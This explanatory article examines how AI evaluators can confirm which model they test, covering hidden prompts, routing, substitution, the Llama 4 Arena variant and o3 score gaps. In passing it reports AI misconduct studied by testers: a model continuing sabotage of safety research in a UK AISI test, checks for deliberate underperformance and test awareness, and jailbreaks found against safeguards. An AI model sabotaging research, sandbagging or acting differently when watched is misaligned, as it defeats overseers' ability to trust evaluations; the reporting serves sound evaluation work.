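# How evaluators can know which AI system they are testing

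## What stands between an evaluator's question and the answer

An AI evaluation is a test of how an AI system behaves, such as how well it writes code or how often it gives dangerous instructions. The evaluator may be a red-teamer, who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, or an auditor, a benchmark operator or a government institute. Few evaluators have a copy of the model they report on. A large language model is essentially a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and the leading companies mostly keep those files on their own servers. The evaluator sends text over the internet, receives text back, and reports the results under the model's name.

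Evaluators infer the name of the system they are testing, usually without checking it. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), an outside auditor typically sees only a fixed user-facing interface and has no control over the prompts, the sampling settings or the provider's logs.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) states the problem formally. The provider advertises a target model, which answers a prompt x with the text y with probability $P_{spec}(y|x)$. The replies users receive follow $P_{actual}(y|x)$, the behaviour of whatever the provider actually runs. The two match on every prompt if the provider is honest, and differ on some prompts if it has substituted another model. A substituted service could match the target model on recipes and homework and differ only on the handful of prompts that make up a safety test.

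### One request, from screen to reply

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model refuses to help grow a dangerous virus. Which safeguards apply may depend on the evaluator's account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one set of weights in two configurations: Fable 5.1 for the general public, and Mythos 5.1, with looser biology safeguards, for vetted people and organisations. Two evaluators with different accounts could therefore correctly report different refusal rates for the same weights.

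The evaluator's program sends its request to an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests for a model. The endpoint may be run by the model's developer, by a host, which is a company that serves models whether or not it made them, or by a reseller, which passes requests on to another company's endpoint. Each additional company can alter the request or the reply. The model behind a name can also change, because many names are aliases that the provider can later point to a different snapshot, or fixed set of weights. The same test run under the same name in June and September may therefore measure two different models.

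The question may next pass through a router, software that chooses which model answers. The product name then refers to a group of models, and a test of the product measures the mixture of models the router picked for those prompts.

The provider or developer usually places text called a system prompt before the user's question. The user often cannot see it, and it can reverse a test result without changing the model's weights. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found an example by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o lists of good and bad words and asked it to put a model's name beside each word. On the public website, it favoured its own name over that of Google's Gemini on 98% of items. Through the API, the interface for programs, the figure was 53%, no different from chance, although the API version should have mirrored the website. The researchers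 suspected the website's system prompt, which is widely believed to begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. When they added one such line to their API requests, the preference returned, at 94%. If one laboratory had tested GPT-4o through the website and another through the API, the first would have reported a strong self-preference and the second none.

Many hosts add hidden prompts. *who do llms self identify as*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, started with 238 models on the reseller OpenRouter and had to drop 58 because no available host served them without extra text. It checked for extra text by sending a single word such as "hi" and looking at how many tokens (word fragments) the host reported. A count above about ten means that someone has added text.

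A safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers, may then intervene. If it blocks the question about the virus, the evaluator records a refusal that the named model never made. If it diverts the question, another model answers, which is called fallback.

The model's weights come into play only at this stage, and they may not be at full precision. Quantization stores the numbers more coarsely so that the model costs less to run, and the rounded copy can give different answers under the same name. Serving software turns the model's probabilities into text, and the answers also depend on its settings, such as how often it picks an unlikely word and how heavily it penalises repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting substituted models, treats such settings as legitimate choices that shift a whole batch of answers from the genuine model. An evaluator therefore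 cannot conclude from unfamiliar behaviour that the model is a different one.

An output filter may then cut or replace the finished text, in which case the evaluator is grading the filter as well as the model. In some products sold as AI, a person writes the reply or corrects it before it is sent. The test then measures that person's skill and attention, so evaluators can't use the result to predict what the software would do alone.

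### Four ways for the name to mislead

These parts give rise to four failures. With a changed version, all the evaluator's requests go to weights other than those the name implies, such as a newer snapshot, a special build, or a reseller's cheaper model. With a hidden prompt, the weights are correct, but instructions the evaluator can't see alter the output. With routing, the weights vary between requests, so the results mix several models. With a human operator, a person does some of the work credited to the system.

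The failures need separate names because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, would expose altered weights and miss a hidden prompt entirely. (A correctly identified model may still behave differently when it notices a test, which is a separate problem.)

Any of the four can be deliberate or accidental, and disclosed or silent. The evaluator can correct the results only if the change is disclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a deliberate and disclosed change, in which another model answers and the company's apps show a notice. At its first release, the same model also had a deliberate, silent limit on its help with building frontier AI models, which Willison (2026) drew attention to under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Accidental changes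 almost always start out silent, because a provider cannot announce a fault it has not found.

Evaluators have to look harder for a deliberate substitution than an accidental one, because a company that swaps models for profit can tune the swap to pass whatever check it expects. Intent is also hard to establish from outside. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran an identity test on 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers, and 11 failed. The test compares outputs, so a failure shows a mismatch but not who caused it or why.

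### What a mixture does to a number

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on the named model and 2% of the time on a more cautious substitute. If a share d of the prompts goes to the substitute, the measured success rate is

(1 − d) × 10% + d × 2%.

If a router diverts a random 30% of requests from a model with a 10% rate to one with a 2% rate, the measured rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%. This is about a quarter too low, but an evaluator with 100 prompts would be unlikely to notice, because chance alone moves a 10% rate by about three points in either direction. Reading the answers would not help much either, since *API-TAIL* describes partial substitution as "invisible in any single response".

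If a safety classifier diverts 90 of every 100 dangerous prompts to the substitute, the rate falls to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Of 100 attacks, the ten that reach the named model produce one success on average, and the ninety that reach the substitute produce 1.8. Nearly two thirds of the successes that the evaluator attributes to the named model therefore come from the substitute.

In principle, an evaluator could recover the named model's success rate by subtracting the substitute's share of the successes from the measured rate and dividing by 1 − d. This requires knowing both d and the substitute's own success rate, which a silent substitution conceals. Even if the evaluator knew both, the division would magnify any error in the measured rate, by a factor of 1.4 in the random case, where the divisor is 0.7, and by a factor of 10 in the classifier case, where it is 0.1. In the classifier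 case, a single extra success in 100 attacks would move the estimate for the named model from 10% to 20%.

A worse problem, which more prompts would not fix, is that the attacks reaching the named model may not be representative. A router that diverts prompts at random leaves the model a fair sample of the attacks, but a classifier leaves it only those classified as harmless. The model's success rate on those may be well above or well below its rate on the full set. The 10% in the calculation above was assumed for convenience.

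The 2.8% figure is a good estimate of how often attacks succeed against the product customers use, which is what many readers want to know. But printing it beside the model's name is a mistake, because it measures the whole product. Evaluators already have to decide how to report such results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a blended score for Claude Fable 5 after finding that another model had answered roughly 8% of the tasks in its place.

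A substitute can also make the named model look worse. When Anthropic ran its behavioural audit of Fable 5.1 with fallback switched on, several scores got slightly worse because the models that took over behaved less well.

### Asking the model its name

Evaluators can ask a system which model it is, but an unexpected answer could mean either that a different model is running or that the right model is giving the wrong name. In January 2026, a user of Antigravity, a coding program, selected Claude Opus 4.5, asked which model it was, and got the answer "Claude Sonnet 4". In the forum thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), the user asked which explanation was correct, and whether the program had switched models to save on usage.

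A name would be good evidence if the named model gave it reliably and other models seldom did. Neither condition holds.

In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 current models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) named the exact model, and all 20 came from two models that were right every time. Another 44% correctly gave the company or model family but not the version. A quarter named a different company's model. Claude-Sonnet-5 answered "GPT-5" in all ten trials, so getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that the answer is correct.

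The LessWrong survey makes the problem look milder. *who do llms self identify as* put short identity questions to 190 models in eight languages, with no system prompt, and counted an answer as wrong only if it gave the wrong family name. About 60% of the models did this at least once, but wrong names made up only about 8% of all answers, and the median model gave one less than 1% of the time. The two results are compatible because most models seldom name a rival but a few do it constantly, and those few have a large effect on the total in a small group. Two of the 25 models that Yan and colleagues tested account for almost a third of the wrong-company answers. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which kind of model they are testing. Errors also vary with the language of the question and the host. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, and the same model erred significantly more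 often through Google's cloud than through Anthropic's own endpoint.

A model can give the wrong name because it cannot check its own identity. It produces a name the way it produces any other text, from patterns in its training data and from whatever the system prompt contains. When challenged, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which often gives its name as Claude, accurately replied, "I can't actually inspect my own source code or weights". *Some models don't identify with their official name*, which records that exchange, suggests that models pick up wrong names from online text about ChatGPT and its rivals, and from the outputs of other models, which some developers use as training data. A commenter there doubted that training on other models' outputs explains every case, since some models trained on text from before 2022 answer "Siri" or "Alexa". A wrong name is therefore weak evidence that a model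 was trained on another's outputs, and even weaker evidence that a host has swapped the model.

The second condition, that other models seldom give the name, fails just as badly. The paper *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi models give the name Claude unprompted, and that Kimi K3 will reproduce Claude's dated version names, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, when a tester supplies the beginning of its answer. An answer that gives an exact version name is therefore no more trustworthy than a vague one.

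Developers can also train a model to call itself by a particular name. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their origins indirectly, through riddles, stories and images, and found direct wrong answers in 0% to 82% of conversations. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Another AI model graded the answers without human labels, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But drops of that size suggest that training can make a model give a name out of habit, and that anyone who trains a substitute model can teach it the same name.

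A dishonest host has an easier option, which is to tell the model that it is a different one. Lehr and colleagues added one line to the system prompt telling GPT-4o that it was Gemini, and the model then paired words like "I" and "me" with Gemini on about 94% of items. A provider can just as easily stop a model from revealing its name. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) counts roughly 300 attempts by users to make anonymous models identify themselves, none of which produced a credible answer.

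Asking a model whether it wrote a sample of text works no better. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to pick which of ten models had produced a passage, and they scored close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Evaluators cannot rely on a system's answer even to the simpler question of whether they are talking to a machine. Anthropic tested this under the heading "Lying about identity", with system prompts that gave Claude the persona of a named human professional, such as a fertility counsellor or an asylum lawyer. When users asked, usually directly, whether they were talking to a human, Claude Fable 5 acknowledged being an AI in 99% of cases. It did so in 59% of cases on a harder set, in which the prompts insisted more strongly on the persona and users probed indirectly, for instance by asking to meet in person. The test did not cover whether a model names itself correctly, but it shows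 how much an operator's instructions can change what a model says about itself, even on a point where its developer has trained it to be honest. If a person is writing the replies, asking which model is answering is useless, because the person can type the name of any model.

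## Llama 4 Maverick, 2025: the ranked version was not the released one

A well-documented case of a changed version comes from Arena, a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was called LMArena at the time of these events. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models the site has picked, shown side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains.

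The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. Each model gets a number R, and the site chooses the numbers that best fit the whole record of wins and losses. On Arena's scale, which resembles the one used in chess, model A should beat model B with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

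Two models with equal ratings have an even chance of winning. With a lead of 100 points, the higher-rated model wins about 64% of the time, and with a lead of 11 points, just under 52%. Because the method accounts for each opponent's strength, the site can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

Hiding model names stops a model's reputation from swaying voters, but it doesn't establish which weights produced the answers. Arena depends on the developer to supply the right weights for a model that is not yet public.

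### The launch and the retest

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of two models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Arena's scores are still called Elo after the chess rating system it first used.) That score put Maverick in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version that earned it was not the one people could download.

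The words "experimental chat version" were easy to miss. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported Maverick's second place on the day of the launch, and later added a correction to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) admitting he had overlooked them.

In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that many users found Llama 4 behaved very differently on Arena than on other services, even when they used the system prompt Meta recommended. Trying that prompt was a sensible check, because a missing system prompt could have caused the same difference. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on hosts that had not yet got their software working properly, which was plausible in the first few days. The users' comparisons could not establish the cause, but a close reading of Meta's own wording did.

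Two days after the launch, Arena said in a public statement that Meta had interpreted its rules in a way it did not expect from a developer. The statement, quoted in The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), added that Meta should have made clear that Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena promised to tighten its policies and to test the version on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish weights. It also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's head-to-head contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

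The drop of 30 places exaggerates the gap in quality. The Decoder noted that many models on the list were only a few points apart, so a modest difference in rating can lower a model's rank by many places. The released model also did better on the combined benchmark index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists it as 15th of 101 models at its release.

### Why voters preferred the experimental version

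In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used the published contests to measure how the two versions differed. They ran the contest prompts through the released weights, then asked another AI model which version's answer to each prompt showed more of a given trait. The score for a trait is roughly the share of answer pairs in which the experimental version showed more of it, minus the share in which it showed less. A score of 1 would mean that the experimental version showed more of the trait in every pair.

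The experimental version scored 0.97 for wordiness, 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.95 for enthusiasm. These scores are close to the maximum, so an evaluator with both sets of answers could have told the versions apart after reading a handful. The experimental version was also less formal and slightly worse at following a requested output format (−0.14), which would matter to a programmer whose software reads the answers.

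The same team had measured what Arena voters like, using 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. Voters' choices correlated with more structured formatting (0.17) and greater length (0.16), somewhat more strongly than with factual correctness (0.11). Voters tended to reject answers that were concise, evasive or open about their own limitations. On each of those traits, the experimental Maverick differed from the released one in the direction voters favoured, though only slightly for evasiveness and admitting limitations. These correlations can't show that length itself won votes, but they fit Arena's description of a model customised for human preference.

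Length and formatting account for only part of the model's success. Arena's alternative ranking, called style control, statistically adjusts for both. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth under it, which is still a high rank. Its chatty, enthusiastic tone may explain some of the rest. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* described reading through the contests and being baffled that voters kept choosing answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose". Lambert thought the experimental model's character was "juvenile" and the released model was "quite smart".

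### What Meta had disclosed

Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the Arena entry as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena". Meta had also disclosed the variant twice, in the launch post and in the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. The Verge judged that the company had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* agreed that the rules did not forbid customised versions, but objected that readers were not told that the score belonged to a different model from the free one.

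That objection seems right. A careful reader could learn that the two versions differed, but could not have known that the difference amounted to 30 places in the ranking. Someone who saw only the leaderboard, or a news story based on it, would naturally have credited the score to the model they could download.

Yann LeCun made a more serious allegation in January 2026, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a startup. In passages quoted by Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had raised its scores by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving Meta on poor terms and did not say which scores were affected. If his remark is accurate, though, the problem went beyond Arena, and a table of Llama 4's benchmark scores could combine the best results from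 different versions, so that no single model had achieved them all. Al-Dahle's April 2025 denial does not contradict LeCun, because it addressed a different accusation, that Meta had trained its models on the test questions.

### Picking the best of many variants

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined records of about two million Arena contests covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that companies were testing privately under codenames, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The exact count could be off because the data included the models' own answers about their identity, which are weak evidence, but Arena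 disputed many of the paper's other figures and did not dispute this count.

Private testing can raise a score even if no variant is better than the others. Every rating contains some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes. A company that tests N variants and publishes only the highest score therefore tends to publish a lucky one. In symbols, if $\hat{\beta}_k$ is the measured rating of variant k, then

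$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \dots, \hat{\beta}_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

when the variants are equally good on average and their measured ratings vary at all. The size of the gain depends on how widely the ratings scatter. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9σ.

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Under the bell-curve assumption, the first figure implies a σ of about 65 points and the second a σ of about 27.

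Arena focused on this weakness in its rebuttal, arguing that the scatter was chosen arbitrarily and that the simulation had nothing to do with how the site behaves. It calculated that a company testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in after the release.

The researchers also tried the strategy on the real site. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise, but a company can exploit that noise by publishing only its best score. The researchers then entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059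 and 1097, with nine models in between. Those margins overlap too, so the experiment shows that picking the best score can change a model's rank but gives only a rough idea of how much.

Arena is probably right that the part of the gain due to luck is small and temporary. The part due to real differences between variants lasts, and Arena considers this good because testing helps companies find their best model. That argument works only if the company releases the winning variant. In Maverick's case, voters chose a model that never became available for download, so the public did not benefit from the choice.

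The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. But in the same reply it promised to revise the rules to explicitly allow multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

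### Arena's present rules

Companies may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, marks such a model's score as preliminary after release until enough new votes have come in. This corrects for most of the score gain that comes from luck.

The policy also limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use, with an exception for a model that its developer has publicly promised to release within two weeks. That developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

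Under these rules, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick or make a false written statement to present its score as it did. But the policy does not specify how Arena would discover a difference between the ranked and released versions, so it relies mainly on the developer's honesty and on outsiders noticing, as they did in 2025. It also lets a provider choose the system prompt for a public model, so even the released version could earn its rating with the help of instructions that other users don't have.

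### Running the public weights

Arena resolved the Maverick case by testing the weights Meta had published, which is the most direct remedy for a changed version. An evaluator who downloads the weights can check the file's hash against the published one, choose the system prompt and settings, and run the model without the developer. The evaluator then knows which weights produced the answers. Arena did not say in its statement whether it ran Maverick on its own machines or through a host. If it used a host, it still had to trust that company to serve the weights unaltered.

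The check is expensive for a model of this size. Maverick has 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), and Meta says it needs a server with several data-centre processors. A quantized copy would be cheaper to run but less faithful to the original.

Testing the released weights also doesn't show how the version they replaced behaved. Findeis and colleagues could no longer access the experimental Maverick, and they could compare it with the released model only because Arena had kept and published its answers. An evaluator who records only scores can't make this comparison later.

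Evaluators can't do the check on a closed model because the developer doesn't release the file. They can repeat a test through the public endpoint, as Arena's rules provide, and get a fair score for what customers get that day. But the developer runs that endpoint too, so evaluators have no independent copy to compare it with. The score may also go out of date. In March 2025, an OpenAI model served under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest reached second place on Arena, and Willison (2025) warned developers against building on that alias because it tended to change without notice.

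When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it also did not release the weights, and it offered outside programmers only a private preview for selected partners (Fortune, 2026). If Meta had entered a special version of Muse Spark on Arena that month, the site would have had no public weights to test instead.

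## Testing before release: which snapshot outsiders receive

Outsiders testing a closed model before release must use whatever copy the developer supplies, which often differs from the one customers will use. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early snapshots (also called checkpoints) since the launch of GPT-4. Anthropic also gives outsiders unfinished versions.

Developers have good reasons to give outsiders a version that differs from the released one. A test can influence the decision to release a model only if it comes before that decision, when the developer may still be training the model and adjusting its safeguards. Testers also learn little about whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus if it refuses to answer, because an attacker may later find a way around the refusal. So developers give some testers a "helpful-only" version, which follows harmful instructions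 that the product would refuse.

If skilled testers can't get useful weapons advice out of a helpful-only version, customers probably can't get it from the product with safeguards either. If the testers succeed, they have shown what the model can do, but not how often customers would get the same help, since that depends on safeguards that the tested version lacked. Testing with the safeguards on measures how hard they are to beat, but a model that keeps refusing may still have a dangerous ability. Early snapshots are better evidence of what the finished model can do than of what it can't, because later training usually adds ability.

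### The two o3 scores

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company said o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%.

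OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said on the December livestream that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each answer. As with Meta's "experimental chat version" of Llama 4, the qualification was public but easy to miss. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later one with 290.

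Even on very generous assumptions, the new problems don't account for the whole gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers. Suppose Epoch AI carried all 180 older problems into the new version, and all 29 solved problems were old ones. The released o3 would then have scored 29 out of 180, or 16%, on the old set. Epoch AI has also published ten problems, which it leaves out of the 290. If all ten were old problems and o3 could solve every one, its score would rise to 39 out of 180, or 22%. To match OpenAI's figure, o3 would have needed at least 45 correct answers, or 25%.

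Both o3 scores also predate corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 the organisation corrected 123 of the roughly 300 problems in the first three tiers and removed five more. The errors make both scores less reliable, but they don't obviously explain why one is two and a half times the other. Our World in Data notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the company trained o3 on the problems.

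A second benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, because its operator tested both versions on the same kind of hidden tasks. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that are easy for most people but have been hard for AI models. In December 2024 it tested o3 at OpenAI's invitation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

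The released model did much worse. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong, but the score would still have been only 60% if all seven had been correct. At high it returned only 37 answers, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because the answers that arrived first tended to be on easier puzzles. There is therefore no reliable score for the released model at full effort, which would have been the most useful comparison.

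OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the production o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The released version could process images and had less computing power available per question, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The December version's training data had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI had not directly trained the released version on ARC puzzles.

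OpenAI has confirmed that the model changed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of either gap the change caused. Practice on ARC puzzles may have helped the December model with ARC but would have done little for its mathematics, so the two gaps need not have the same cause. More computing also raises scores. The 172-fold increase added 12 points on ARC, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking simulations in which ten times as many tokens improved results by up to 59%. Neither effect is as large as a jump from 10% to 25%, though the tasks are very different. Even so, given Chen's remark, computing is the most likely main cause of the FrontierMath gap. To settle the question, someone would have to run the December snapshot on the same problems with the released model's computing budget, and only OpenAI has that snapshot.

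ARC Prize dealt with the confusion well. On the day o3 came out, it put a notice at the top of its December post. It now calls the earlier system "o3-preview", which the December headline had called o3.

### Who tested which Claude

Anthropic gave much more detail about versions in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Like the later 5.1 pair, these are one set of weights with different safeguards, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted partners. Every result in the card comes from the final snapshots unless the text specifies otherwise. The exceptions matter more than this rule for outside testers, since Anthropic gives external evaluators different iterations of a model, some with harmlessness training (which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests) and some without.

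| Tester | What it received | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Biology red-teamers, internal and from Deloitte | Mostly an earlier, helpful-only snapshot | Help with biological weapons |
| METR | A pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 | Ability to automate AI research |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early checkpoints of Mythos 5 | Hacking and autonomy |
| UK AI Security Institute | A pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 | Sabotage of safety research |
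| UK AI Security Institute | The launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Jailbreaks (ways around safeguards) |
| Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, ALICE | Mostly Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Jailbreaks |

In biology, red-teaming, trials of how much the model helped people plan an attack, and automated tests on known weapons all used the earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic says in a footnote that it "did not directly compare performance" between that version and the final Mythos 5, but expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be "broadly similar". A few pages later it calls the earlier snapshot "representative", based on the same expectation.

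The expectation is reasonable, since both are versions of the same model, but a small difference between them could still matter. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the world-class experts needed to develop novel weapons, and described this as a much less clear judgement than for its previous models.

The worrying and reassuring evidence also came from different versions. The most worrying result was from the final Mythos 5. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered fungus, two of three teams led by general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant-disease specialists. One of the more reassuring results, a trial in which every team's attack plan had critical gaps, came mostly from the earlier snapshot. Anthropic could fairly easily have made at least a rough comparison of the two versions. It had automated tests of genetic sequence design that did not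 provoke refusals, and it ran them on the final model but not on the helpful-only version.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, had API access to its snapshot. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and received "a small amount of additional information" from Anthropic. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully automate large research projects lasting several weeks, but said its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. If training continued after METR's snapshot was taken, its conclusion about large research projects would be somewhat weaker still for the released model.

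The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed each of several models partway through a record of an AI agent sabotaging safety research and counted how often the model continued the sabotage. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, Mythos Preview 2%, and the two Opus models 1%. The institute had rerun the test on the release checkpoints of the older models, but it had only a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it may have narrowed or widened by launch.

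The jailbreak tests show that a change of version can slow an attacker down. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt a method that had worked on an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch configuration. Most of the recorded attacks targeted a substitute model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards. By 5 June, a public competition had received about 100,000 attempts against it, and two had succeeded, each on a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 attempts, none successful. Opus 4.8 was a fair substitute in some respects, because it used the same classifier and Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models could usually complete. But the safeguards also include a probe, which detects attacks from a model's internal activity, and Anthropic had to train a separate probe for each model. The company acknowledges that the two systems are not identical.

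The institute's red-teamers tested the launch version of the safeguards and found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests against the same version and got no help from Fable 5. Since the version was the same, the difference probably comes from the attackers' methods, so readers need to know a tester's methods as well as the version to interpret a result.

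Anthropic published statements from METR and the institute, but none of them describes a check on which model weights were being tested. The testers knew which model they had because Anthropic told them. The statements also put the model's name in square brackets, as in "[Claude Mythos 5]", which suggests that an editor replaced a different label the testers had written. If so, readers have only Anthropic's assurance that the model tested under that label is the product on sale.

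Published accounts of outside testing sometimes omit which snapshot was tested. In its 2026 playbook, OpenAI describes how Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. OpenAI reports that the model answered correctly but showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of samples. The playbook does not identify the snapshot Apollo had, although it recommends that evaluators' reports identify the tested system, including the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and its safeguards.

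### What evaluators are entitled to know

Most outside evaluators have no legal right to any of this information, so they get what they can negotiate. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when assessments happen, what they cover and what the evaluators publish.

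The European Union's AI Act gives stronger powers, but to the European Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading information, which could include a false statement about which version the Commission is looking at, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, the Commission can test the model itself, because the documents were not enough or to investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

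What those experts could verify depends on their access. Through an API, they would, like METR, see only what the provider chose to serve. With the weights and the machines that run them, they could compare the file in use with the file they had received. The Commission's draft rules for these evaluations allowed both kinds of access. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* lists API access, internal access, source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure among the options. The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises it as covering the technical means of access and the selection of experts. Articles 91 and 92 thus allow the Commission to seek strong evidence of a model's identity, but they don't require a provider to prove that its endpoint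 runs the model it sells.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, relies on documentation. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. For each model, signatories write a report that includes external evaluations, and they keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. If kept well, the records could help an investigator work out years later which snapshot a tester had, but the investigator would still be relying on the company's own account.

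Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped develop one called AEF-1 with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. In applying it, SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the deployed product, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and also for versions without safety filters or safety training. It publishes which configurations it had for each evaluation and tells readers if its access was too limited. This would have prevented most of the confusion over o3. But an evaluator can disclose only what it knows, so if a developer supplied the wrong snapshot, SecureBio would unknowingly misreport which one it had tested.

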